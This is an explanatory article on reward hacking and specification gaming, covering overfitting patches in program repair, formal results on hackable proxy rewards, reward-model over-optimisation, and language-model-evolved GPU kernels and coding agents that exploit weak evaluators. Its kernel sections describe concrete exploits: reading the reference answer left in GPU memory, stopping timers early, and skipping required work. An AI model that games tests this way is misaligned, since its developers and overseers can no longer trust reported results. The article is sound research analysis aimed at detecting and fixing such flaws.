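In another libtiff bug, a faulty condition sent some valid images to a routine meant for malformed ones. SPR's first patches made the condition always false, so the routine never ran. Opad's malformed images exposed the mistake, and SPR found the correct patch after 13 rejections. This was the only additional bug that Opad helped SPR fix.

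Opad also rejected correct patches for three bugs, because fixing the original fault let the program reach other faults. SPR correctly repaired 11 bugs without the checks, 12 with the crash check alone, and 10 with all the checks.

Results on Defects4J were similar. *Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (2017) reports that generated tests can change which patch a tool finds but are not effective at turning incorrect patches into correct ones. Tests that take their expected outputs from the faulty program can stop a patch from breaking behaviour that already works, but they can't specify what the broken part should do.

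### Specifications

A formal specification defines correct behaviour for inputs that the tests don't cover. Qi and colleagues cite AutoFix-E, which repairs programs written in Eiffel. Programmers in that language write contracts, which are conditions that must hold before and after each routine runs. A tool can then guarantee that a patch satisfies the contracts, but the patch may still be wrong if the contracts are incomplete or incorrect. Few existing programs have contracts. Smith and colleagues counted 4,685 Python-related packages in the Debian operating system in 2014, of which only 43 used the most popular contract library.

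Formal methods do little to prevent overfitting if the specification still comes from the tests. Nopol, which derives its conditions with a logical solver, still overfitted. Le, Thung and colleagues found overfitting in other repair tools that analyse a program's meaning and construct patches from constraints.

ClearView infers its specification by recording conditions that always hold while a program runs normally. When an attack violates one of these conditions, ClearView tries patches that restore it. A hostile team attacked the Firefox browser through ten security holes, and ClearView blocked the attacks on nine. At least four of the nine patches were also correct, although Qi and colleagues note that correctness was not ClearView's goal.

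### The reply from GenProg's developers

Le Goues and colleagues accept that tests give only partial evidence of quality, but they think the usual standard of correctness, a match with the developers' own fix, is probably too strict. GenProg repaired openldap, a directory server, by removing a faulty loop that checked large request tags. Unlike the developers' fix, this limited tags to 127, but openldap defines only 30 tags, so the two versions behave identically in practice.

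They also argue that deleting functionality is sometimes acceptable. In a case study, GenProg closed a security hole in a web server's copy of php but also disabled the replacement of single characters in text. The team replayed thousands of past requests, and the share of php responses that changed was statistically indistinguishable from zero. If a server is under attack and no engineer is available, such a patch may well be better than none.

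This point about the target is fair, because an emergency patch and a permanent fix have different purposes. But past requests are also a limited test. The libtiff patches that removed an overflow check might have looked harmless on ordinary images too, because the danger came from images an attacker would design.

### Judging patches in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still judge whether a patch is correct mainly by comparing it with the developers' fix. *ComPass* (2026), a paper on assessing patches automatically, calls a patch plausible if it passes the test suite, correct if it is also equivalent in meaning to the fix the developers intended, and overfitting if it passes but is not equivalent. According to Le Goues and colleagues, researchers usually make this comparison by hand, and use generated tests, held-out tests and random inputs as additional evidence.

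Language models now write many of the patches, and benchmarks such as SWE-bench, which give AI agents real software problems, also use tests to grade the patches. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026) classifies the mistakes that language models make in program repair. Of these mistakes, 16.38% were overfitting patches, which passed every developer-written test but were still wrong. This figure is a share of the mistakes, not of passing patches, so it can't be compared with the Defects4J figures.

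Comparing patches by hand is slow, so researchers also train models to predict whether a patch that passes the tests is correct. *On the Effectiveness of Code Representation in Deep Learning-Based Automated Patch Correctness Assessment* (2026) examines this approach. If a repair tool uses such a prediction to decide which patch to keep, the prediction becomes part of the test, and the tool can keep a wrong patch because the model misclassifies it as correct. *Decided or Open?* (2026) covers how to compare repair tools when nobody knows which patches are correct. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) proposes a framework with five dimensions of evidence for handling uncertain verdicts, for AI coding agents as well as older tools.

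Wrong patches can still mislead people who only want suggestions. Le Goues and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which developers who saw overfitting patches were less likely to fix the bug, although correct patches helped more than overfitting ones hurt.

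## Reward functions and learned reward models

A repair tool's test suite scores a finished program, whereas in reinforcement learning the test scores an agent's behaviour as it acts. The optimiser adjusts the agent's *policy*, the rule that sets how likely the agent is to take each action in each situation, to increase a score called the *proxy reward*. This score comes from a hand-written formula or a trained model. The *true reward* measures what the designers wanted. Since 2022, researchers have proved when raising the proxy reward can lower the true reward, and measured how the two diverge as optimisation continues.

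### The boat race and the list of examples

The best-known case comes from Coast Runners, a boat-racing computer game. The designers wanted the boat to finish the race as quickly as possible, but rewarded it for hitting green blocks along the track. It learned to go in circles and hit the same blocks over and over. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* presented the case in December 2016 as an example of a misspecified reward. Earlier that year, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four co-authors, had discussed reward hacking and helped make it a research topic.

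Victoria Krakovna and colleagues compiled an extensive list of such cases and wrote an essay on specification gaming for DeepMind (2020). They attribute the boat's behaviour to reward shaping, which gives an agent small rewards on the way to its goal to make learning easier. Shaping can change which policy is best unless the rewards are potential-based, meaning that the agent gains by moving to a better position and loses the same amount by moving back. With potential-based rewards, a boat that circled back to where it started would gain nothing.

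### When a proxy can be hacked

The first formal definition of reward hacking came from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Write J(π) for the total reward that a policy π earns on average. A proxy is *hackable* on a given set of policies if the set contains two policies, π and π′, such that

J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π).

A proxy reward is hackable if moving from some policy π to another policy π′ improves the score but makes the outcome worse. An unhackable proxy can still give some policies equal scores when the designers prefer one to another, as long as it never scores the worse policy higher.

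Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point of true reward. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable, provided the robot either always or never cleans each room.

That second proxy fails once the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, on half of all days, averages 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward. A robot that cleans only the kitchen, every day, scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, so the proxy ranks the worse robot higher.

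Skalse and colleagues call a proxy reward unhackable if switching to a policy that scores higher on the proxy never lowers the true reward. They proved that when all policies are allowed, including those that choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every pair of policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value.

The reason is geometric. A policy's value is the reward for each action in each state, multiplied by how often the policy takes that action there (with later visits usually counting for less) and added up. Value is therefore linear in these visit counts, and each reward function corresponds to an arrow pointing in the direction in which value rises fastest. Let p and t be the arrows for the proxy and the true reward, both scaled to length 1, and let θ be the angle between them. Now change the policy so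 that its visit counts move a short distance along p − t. The two values change in proportion to:

- proxy: p · (p − t) = 1 − cos θ
- true reward: t · (p − t) = cos θ − 1

Unless θ is zero, the first is positive and the second is negative. For the cleaning robot, moving in this direction means cleaning the attic and bedroom slightly more often and the kitchen much less often. The argument requires a set of policies with room to move in every direction. Restricting the set to policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy, or to policies that are nearly deterministic, still leaves that room.

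For a finite set of policies, Skalse and colleagues found that a non-trivial unhackable proxy always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition they had missed, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. It also extends the impossibility result to simulators. An agent trained in an imperfect simulator can almost always find a pair of policies that the simulator ranks in the wrong order, and even a finite set of policies does not guarantee an exception.

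The theorem shows that a bad move exists, but not that training will make it or how much harm it would do. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict". It counts a proxy for dishwashing as hackable if some policy solves climate change and leaves the dishes dirty, although training on dishes would hardly ever produce such a policy. They suggest ignoring small losses, or weighting each reversal by how likely training is to encounter it.

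*Correlated Proxies* (2024) also calls the definition too restrictive and proposes another, which starts from a reference policy, such as a language model before reward training. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under that policy, so that it is reasonable to optimise. Reward hacking occurs if the policy that maximises the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. Under this definition, a policy whose true reward rises and then falls, ending only slightly above where it began, has not hacked its reward.

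### More capable agents

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether training finds the bad policies. They built nine flawed proxy rewards across four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the Atari game *Riverraid*. They trained policies of different sizes on each proxy and measured the true reward.

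For five of the nine proxies, larger networks earned more proxy reward and less true reward, and in four of those five the change was sudden. In one traffic task, the true reward was for short commutes and the proxy was average speed. Small networks merged a car from the ramp into the motorway traffic, which slowed the other cars slightly. Above a certain size, the networks kept the car stopped on the ramp. Average speed rose because most of the cars were already on the motorway, but the average commute got longer. Pan and colleagues call such jumps phase transitions and warn that they are hard to predict from the trend among smaller networks.

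Other kinds of capability had similar effects. More training on *Riverraid* raised both the proxy and true rewards at first, then lowered the true reward. Finer control over a car's acceleration left the proxy reward about the same but reduced the true reward.

Checking that a proxy correlates with the true reward would not have prevented this. In most cases, though not in the traffic task above, the correlation was strongly positive even for the trained policies.

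Some of these failures are clearer than others. A car stuck on a ramp is a failure by any standard. In the pandemic task, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. This counts as a failure only because the true reward, unlike the proxy, included a political penalty for acting before the public could see a threat. The other four proxies caused no drop in true reward.

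Later work also qualifies the conclusion that more capable systems hack more. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that larger models hacked less, although a 32-billion-parameter model trained with an improved reward still had a hacking rate of 11.9%. *SpecBench* (2026) reports a similar trend among coding agents and suggests that stronger models are better at working out what a specification is meant to achieve. Pan's traffic networks had no written specification to interpret, so extra capacity could only help them increase the proxy reward.

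### Over-optimising a reward model

For most of what people want from a language model, nobody can write a reward formula. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a *reward model* learns to predict which one they will prefer, and the language model then trains to raise the reward model's score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as this last step continues. Human judgements at every stage would have cost too much, so a large reward model stood in for the truth:

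1. They took a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its score as the true reward.
2. A language model generated pairs of responses, and the gold model labelled the better one in each of 100,000 pairs.
3. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. Each served as a proxy.
4. They optimised a language model against a proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by *best-of-n*, which samples n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.
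5. They scored the results with the gold model.

To measure how far optimisation had moved the language model, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the new policy's responses, of the logarithm of how much more likely each response is under the new policy than under the original one. It is zero if nothing has changed. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms. KL divergence behaves like a squared distance, so Gao and colleagues used its square root, d. Setting the original policy's true score to zero, they found that these formulas fit:

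- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The α term is the initial gain from optimisation, and the β term is the loss that eventually overtakes it.

The best-of-n curve, αd − βd², peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero. The peak is therefore at d = α/(2β), with a height of α²/(4β), and the gain falls back to zero at twice that distance. The table uses made-up constants, α = 1 and β = 0.25, which put the peak at d = 2.

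| Responses sampled (n) | Distance d | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first ten samples. The decline after the peak is slow because d grows only with the square root of log n. For reinforcement learning, the same calculation puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1), with a height of β times that distance. The distances for the two methods are not comparable, because reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement.

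Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data only up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so they withstood more optimisation. More training data also helped, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did little better than chance. The size of the language model made little difference to where the peak fell, but Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes.

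Most of the decline has been attributed to responses unlike those the proxy reward model was trained on. For instance, if longer answers were better in every training comparison, the proxy may keep rewarding length even when it no longer improves the answer.

One sample question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten responses, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge". Among 100, it was a description of a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score than the sponge but a much lower gold score. Among 30,000, it was a pothole, which the gold model rated slightly above the sponge. Most people would probably prefer the sponge, so the gold model is itself an imperfect measure of what people want.

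Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out this second gap, between the labels and human intent. The gap also exists when people provide the labels. In an earlier experiment, a robot hand that people judged from video learned to look as if it were grasping a ball.

### Why the distribution of errors matters

A response's proxy score is U = V + X, where V is its true reward and X is the proxy's error. If V and X are independent and normally distributed with the same spread, then on average half of any difference in proxy score is a difference in true reward. Choosing responses with higher proxy scores would then always increase expected true reward, so Gao's declining curves must come from some other kind of error.

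*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines *heavy-tailed* errors, whose extreme values become rarer more slowly than at any exponential rate. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's result implies that such errors come to dominate the highest scores. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the true reward has a much lighter tail than the errors, its average falls back to where it started as selection becomes stricter. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law. If the errors have sufficiently light tails and are independent of the true reward, stricter selection raises the true reward without limit, as long as better responses exist.

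The tail of the reward model's error distribution also determines whether the usual safeguard works. RLHF normally subtracts a penalty proportional to KL divergence, to keep the policy close to the original model, where the reward model is more reliable. Suppose the chance that the reward model overrates one of the original model's responses by more than x is 1/x². A policy that produces errors above 1,000 in 1% of its responses gains at least 10 points of average score, at a KL divergence of about 0.08. A policy that produces errors above 100,000 in 0.01% of its responses gains at least as much, at a KL divergence of about 0.001. As the errors get larger and rarer, the KL divergence needed for the same gain falls towards zero, and the gain comes entirely from the reward model's errors. If the chance of an error above x is instead e^(−x), both policies have a KL divergence of about 10.

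Kwa and colleagues proved that such low-divergence policies exist, but not that training would find them. They then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The scores of 16,000 responses written by a language model looked light-tailed. The scores of random text were ambiguous for one of the reward models, but still consistent with a light tail. A search for text with extreme scores found nothing worth exploiting. Producing the highest-scoring text it found 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of 13.35 and raised the average score by less than 0.03.

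Kwa and colleagues think the true scores in Gao's experiments declined because the reward model's errors depended on the true reward. In their example, the true reward follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Responses with a true reward between −1 and 1 have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2, and the rest have no error. The errors average zero at every level of quality and have light tails. But a score of 6 requires either a response six standard deviations above average or a mediocre one with an error of roughly three standard deviations, and the mediocre ones are far more common. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* describes another kind of dependence, under which the true reward falls faster when the tail of the error is lighter.

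### Later measurements

Recent work on best-of-n supports the emphasis on tails. *Whether or Where?* (2026) simulated selection from up to 512 candidates. The true reward never fell when errors were normally distributed, but it did when they were clearly heavy-tailed, even if the proxy and the true reward were closely correlated. With a mildly heavy tail, the true reward was still rising at 512 candidates, although the theory predicts an eventual decline. A test that stops at a few hundred samples can therefore miss the problem.

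*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) estimates the turning point for questions with right and wrong answers. Suppose both kinds of answer have normally distributed proxy scores, and correct answers score higher on average but wrong ones vary more. The best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at about

n = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / 2(σ_w − σ_c)² )

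where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for correct (c) and wrong (w) answers. If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.3, this is about 260 samples. If the standard deviations differ by 0.5, it is about 7.

Gao and colleagues found no simple law for the effect of the amount of preference data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. In their model, the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the allowed KL divergence. K should therefore grow with log M, because a smaller K wastes data and a larger one risks over-optimisation. For best-of-n, where K is about log n − 1, this implies that n can grow in proportion to M.

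They tested the effect of data using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best true score closely followed √log M, where M is the number of comparisons, with an R² of 0.992 for their smallest proxy. Log M fitted that proxy almost as well, with an R² of 0.990, so the exact form is less certain than the sharply diminishing returns to data. Under √log M, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the gain by only about 40%.

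*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao's formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. The paper used GPT-4's judgements as the ground truth.

The finding about the size of the language model seems less certain. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) used reward models that generate written reasoning before giving a judgement. A policy with 8 billion parameters reached the highest peak but began to decline after about 130 training steps, while a policy with 4 billion began to decline after about 320. The two results may be compatible, because Gao and colleagues measured the position of the peak in KL divergence rather than training steps.

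### Remedies with measured effects

In Gao's experiments, the KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. Training settled sooner, but at any given distance from the original model, the true score was the same with or without the penalty. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

Correcting for length, a common target of reward hacking, did not prevent over-optimisation in the experiments with direct methods and may have made it worse.

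Retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons collected during policy training should help more. If the policy covers a distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, Gao's formula predicts a true score βd log k higher than a single reward model would give. Gao and colleagues did not test this, and the calculation assumes that α and β stay the same from stage to stage.

Another approach is to train several reward models and combine their scores. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes three ways to combine them: the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. The last two are pessimistic, since a response scores well only if no model gives it a very low score. Such ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), they are more robust if their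 members differ from pretraining onwards than if they differ only in fine-tuning, but some mistakes are still rewarded by every member, which leaves no disagreement to penalise.

Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies instead of preventing them. Their detectors compared a policy's actions with those of a trusted, smaller policy and flagged large differences. On a scale where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect, one detector scored 88.1% on the pandemic task but 57.1% on a traffic task, and every detector they reported fell below 60% on at least one task. They add that if developers train a policy to avoid being flagged, the policy can exploit the detector too.

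## GPU programs evolved by language models

The genetic algorithms described so far flip a bit or copy a statement regardless of what the program does, and most such changes break ordinary software. A language model can instead read a few earlier programs and write a new one, so a single step can swap in a different algorithm that still compiles. The score still determines which programs are kept.

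*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how this works in AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind:

1. A person supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator.
2. The system picks earlier programs from a database and puts them in a prompt.
3. A language model writes modified versions.
4. The evaluator compiles and scores them.
5. The highest-scoring correct programs enter the database, and the loop returns to step 2.

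The system can preserve variety by splitting the database into separate populations or by keeping good programs of many different lengths. The language model also biases the search towards code that resembles what people write. This bias makes the search far more efficient, but the search can still find faults in an evaluator.

### Speed and correctness

A GPU kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that does most of the arithmetic in AI. It divides a calculation, such as multiplying two matrices, among thousands of threads that run at the same time. Programmers write kernels for Nvidia's chips in CUDA, an extension of C and C++. Most AI researchers never need to write kernels because they use PyTorch, a library that calls kernels specialists have already written. A new kernel is therefore worth having only if it gives the same answer as PyTorch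 in less time.

The correctness and speed of a GPU program, or kernel, are easy to check automatically, at least in principle. KernelBench, a benchmark from Stanford, has 250 tasks, each with a reference program in PyTorch. *CudaForge* (2025) describes them as 100 basic operations, 100 sequences of operations and 50 full neural networks. A kernel is correct if it compiles and its output matches the reference on every test case. Its speedup is the reference's running time divided by its own.

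A useful kernel also has to handle inputs of other sizes and speed up the larger program that contains it.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which translated PyTorch code into CUDA and then evolved that code to run faster. The company said its kernels ran common operations 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch (Halfacree, 2025, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*). It released more than 17,000 of these kernels.

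Outside users who ran the kernels could not reproduce the gains, and one measured a slowdown. According to Clark in *Import AI 401*, a user who examined the kernels found that some bypassed the correctness check through a fault in how the evaluator handled memory.

*KernelBench v0.1*, the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's update to its own benchmark, explains how a kernel that computes nothing can pass. The PyTorch reference runs first and leaves the correct answer in the GPU's memory. If the evaluator then reads the kernel's output from the same region, it reads the reference's answer instead. Such a kernel is also extremely fast, so an optimiser that selects for speed will strongly favour it.

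Before the announcement, Sakana AI had already discarded early results that reused the output of a previous PyTorch run, but it missed other kernels that exploited the evaluation. In a statement that Halfacree quotes, the company acknowledged the "memory exploit in the evaluation code" and said that the system could also exploit the benchmark's tasks. The company had since strengthened the evaluator, and it apologised to readers. According to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, Ha told Nikkei Asia that the real improvement was nearer 10% to 100%, based on preliminary results. That would be a speedup of 1.1 to 2 times.

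### The revised results

In September 2025, the company published its revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, by Lange, Sun and colleagues. They ran a new version of the system on KernelBench's 200 easier tasks and got an average speedup of 3.13 times. When they excluded 88 tasks that they judged to be flawed, the average fell to 1.49.

Their two examples of "cheating" kernels differ from the memory exploit because both compute what the task asks for. One multiplies a diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere off its diagonal, by an ordinary matrix. Each row of the answer is a row of the second matrix multiplied by one number. The PyTorch reference instead does a full matrix multiplication, mostly with zeros, and the evolved kernel is 51 times faster. The shortcut is valid for every input, but a programmer could get much the same speedup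 by rewriting the PyTorch code. The original announcement had listed a 57-fold speedup on diagonal matrices among its biggest successes.

The other kernel is 123 times faster than its reference. The task is to run a slow operation called a convolution, average the results at each position, and apply softmax, which turns a list of numbers into proportions that add up to 1. But averaging leaves only one number at each position, and the softmax of a single number is always 1. The output is therefore the same constant whatever the input, and the evolved kernel just writes that constant. It would pass on any held-out input. It counts as an unintended pass only because the designers wanted a fast convolution but set a task that doesn't need one.

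To filter out such tasks, Lange and colleagues adapted criteria from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They removed tasks whose outputs all lay between −0.01 and 0.01, or barely changed when the input did. They also used a language model to find references that did unnecessary work, and this check led to most of the exclusions.

They then built a benchmark, robust-kbench, which checks kernels under several starting conditions and input configurations. On its tasks, the evolved kernels were up to 2.5 times faster than PyTorch in the forward pass, in which a network computes its output. Gains were smaller in the backward pass, which computes how to adjust the network during training. Each kernel cost about $5 in model usage and took less than two hours on four GPUs.

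The correctness check in robust-kbench covered several configurations, but the search measured speed on only one. When Lange and colleagues timed the finished kernels on inputs of other sizes, the kernels for two of the simpler operations lost some of their speedup, while a kernel for a larger block of a network kept its speedup. Optimising against the better test produced real gains, but some of these gains depended on the input size used in the search.

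Other researchers remain wary of the kernels from the original release. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compares its own results with those kernels on 59 problems. For each problem, it checks the fastest supposedly correct kernel for gaming and moves on to the next fastest if that kernel fails the check.

### Repairing KernelBench

Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab lists four common kinds of unintended pass:

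- The program contains no new kernel and calls PyTorch or another existing library.
- It contains a new kernel but never runs it.
- The kernel does nothing, and the evaluator reads an old answer from memory.
- The timer stops before the work has finished, or times a different queue of work on the GPU.

The lab recommends comparing any impressive result with the physical limits of the chip. Its example is multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices of 16-bit numbers on an Nvidia H100. This takes 2 × 4,096³, or about 137 billion, operations. The chip can do at most about 990 trillion a second, so the arithmetic needs at least 0.138 milliseconds. Reading both matrices and writing the answer moves about 96 megabytes, which takes at least 0.029 milliseconds. The two can overlap, so the longer time is the limit, and a kernel timed at less than 0.138 milliseconds has not done the multiplication.

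This check catches only impossible speeds. A fake kernel that takes 0.2 milliseconds would pass. The check can also flag a kernel whose answers are right, such as the one that writes a constant. In that case the fault is in the task.

The lab also changed the tasks. Dozens of them had taken only microseconds, so the fixed time needed to launch a kernel could hide any difference in quality. The new versions of the 200 easier tasks should take between 1 and 15 milliseconds. One of the simplest operations, which replaces negative numbers with zero, went from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds. METR had dropped 43 flawed tasks from its own evaluation, but the lab repaired most of the faults and replaced a task only when it saw no fix. For example, it reordered sequences in which a softmax followed an average. It also added an option to draw test inputs from several probability distributions, although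 the normal distribution is still the default.

The lab does not think these measures have solved the problem. New exploits have followed each fix and are often harder to detect, so the lab strongly advises people to inspect high-scoring kernels themselves.

### Visible and hidden scores

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), a workshop study and earlier version of *SpecBench*, measured how often a gain on the test carries over to the target. Three language models improved programs over 100 steps, seeing only a visible score. The researchers then computed a hidden score.

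Zhao and colleagues counted a result as reward hacking if the visible score improved but the hidden score did not. For 43 KernelBench tasks, the visible score was the kernel's speed in isolation, and the hidden score was the training speed of a full neural network that used it. The rate of reward hacking on these tasks was 73.8%. For ten problems from ALE-Bench, a collection of scheduling, packing and similar puzzles, the visible score came from a few test cases and the hidden score from the full set. The rate on these problems was 46.8%.

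Some of these results are clear failures. A kernel that switches off the calculations needed for training may be fast in isolation, but it is useless in a network that has to learn. Others may be good kernels whose gains are too small to detect. If an operation takes up 1% of a network's training time, doubling its speed saves only 0.5%, which ordinary variation between measurements can hide. The 73.8% is therefore a fair measure of how often the gains failed to carry over, but it overstates how often the models exploited the test.

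The gap between visible and hidden gains widened as the search went on, which is harder to explain away. On KernelBench, the share of tasks with a gain on the visible tests exceeded the share with a gain on the hidden tests by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 after 100. Longer searches mostly added gains that did not carry over to the hidden tests.

Zhao and colleagues also showed the model its history and asked whether it was exploiting the benchmark. When they did this after every improvement in the score, the rate of exploitation fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on KernelBench but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on ALE-Bench. Asking after a random 15% of steps also helped on KernelBench, but asking after 10% or 20% did not. There is no obvious reason for 15% to work best, so part of the benefit may be due to chance.

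Selecting on hidden scores looks more promising. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) evolved the code of the agent that carries out the search. Each version worked on a set of tasks using visible scores, but the system kept a new version only if its solutions did better on hidden data. Over eight days, it accepted seven of 99 proposed rewrites. On kernel tasks, which were not used in the selection, the rate of visible gains without hidden ones fell from 55% to 32%. The rate was 39% for an agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years.

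The test covered only 38 combinations of kernel and network, so the improvement amounts to about nine of them. Srikanth and colleagues did not identify which rewrites caused it. One candidate is an instruction, added during the run, reminding the model that its score will depend on hidden data.

Another rewrite changed the evaluation. The hidden scoring program for one task crashed whenever a single test case failed, and the evolved agent included a patch that prevented the crash. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system repaired the fault instead of exploiting it. But an agent loses its score on that task when the program crashes, so selection would have favoured the patch whether or not it was legitimate.

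### How much evolution adds

Even when an evolved program does well, evolution may have contributed little to the result. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, with two much simpler methods. One asks a language model for many independent programs and keeps the best. The other shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran successfully, whatever their scores. With a budget of $20 per problem, the first method matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of nine mathematical problems, and the second did so on six. ShinkaEvolve was run only once per problem, so the exact counts could change. Rewriting one of the problems by hand improved the result more than any of the search methods had.

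Gideoni and colleagues also searched for programs that organise several calls to a language model to answer competition mathematics questions. The search scored each program on only three passes through the questions, so it picked winners partly for their luck, and they did noticeably worse when the researchers tested them again. A simple majority vote among several answers beat them all.

A single run can also rank the methods in the wrong order. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three evolutionary methods 40 times each on five tasks. On a task about planning data transfers, the method that ranked last after one run ranked first when each method kept the best of its 40 runs. They do not estimate how much of the gain comes from evolution, but their results show that comparing one or two runs is an unreliable way to measure this.

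The extra runs also exposed a faulty test. In one task, a program had to schedule three workloads of 100 database transactions each, and the score rose as the total completion time fell. The evaluator checked that no transaction appeared twice, but not that every transaction appeared.

| Method | Best score in 40 runs | Transactions scheduled |
|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 4,386 | 300 of 300 |
| OpenEvolve | 4,973 | about 255 of 300 |
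| AdaEvolve | 21,277 | 3 of 300 |

AdaEvolve's winning program scheduled one transaction from each workload and left out the other 99. Only two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs found this trick, so three runs would have had about a 15% chance of finding it. Running more searches and keeping the best result makes finding such a trick more likely. This helps expose faults in a test, but it can mislead anyone who trusts the top score.

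### Evolved programs in use

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The search tried about 2,500 designs and scored them on validation data. On separate test data, the final design had a weighted error of 2.53%, compared with 3.53% for the starting design. This improvement was smaller than the search scores had suggested. The researchers think the search had partly selected for lucky random starting values, and they reduced the problem by training each design several times before scoring it.

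The improvement was also uneven. In very long prompts, the share of attacks missed fell from 88% with the starting design to 5% with the evolved one. On a collection of known jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around safeguards, it rose from 2% to 11%. The search score had not included jailbreaks.

In a related search for better jailbreaks, AlphaEvolve produced prompts so long that they crashed the server. The evaluator counted missing responses as successes, and the exploit stopped working once the researchers counted them as failures. They recommend starting with a short run, checking measures that the search does not optimise, and fixing the evaluator before a longer run.

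Google has deployed other programs from AlphaEvolve. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that one of them helps assign jobs to machines in Google's data centres and recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. Another made a matrix multiplication kernel used in training Gemini 23% faster on average.

In the Gemini case, AlphaEvolve evolved a rule for splitting the matrices into blocks rather than a whole kernel, using running times measured on the hardware. A poor split makes the multiplication slower but should not change the answer beyond rounding, so the search had little opportunity to gain speed by skipping the work. The AI CUDA Engineer's search could change the whole calculation, so it depended much more on the correctness check.

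## Coding agents trained and graded on tests

The searches for faster GPU programs changed only the programs, but AI companies also use tests to change the language model itself. A *coding agent* is a language model that can read files, edit them and run commands. During reinforcement learning, the agent attempts a programming task many times, the evaluator runs tests on each attempt, and training makes the choices in the successful attempts more likely. A model that learns to exploit tests can do so in any later task, whereas GenProg damaged only one program when it exploited a weak test suite.

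### A reward for passing

Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) describes a recent example. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, built SWE-2 by further training Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Each attempt at a task earned the reward

R = S − λC

where S is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed, C is its cost, and λ sets how much the cost matters. Cognition used a different λ for each of the model's effort levels, so that one training run could produce both a cheap, quick mode and an expensive, thorough one.

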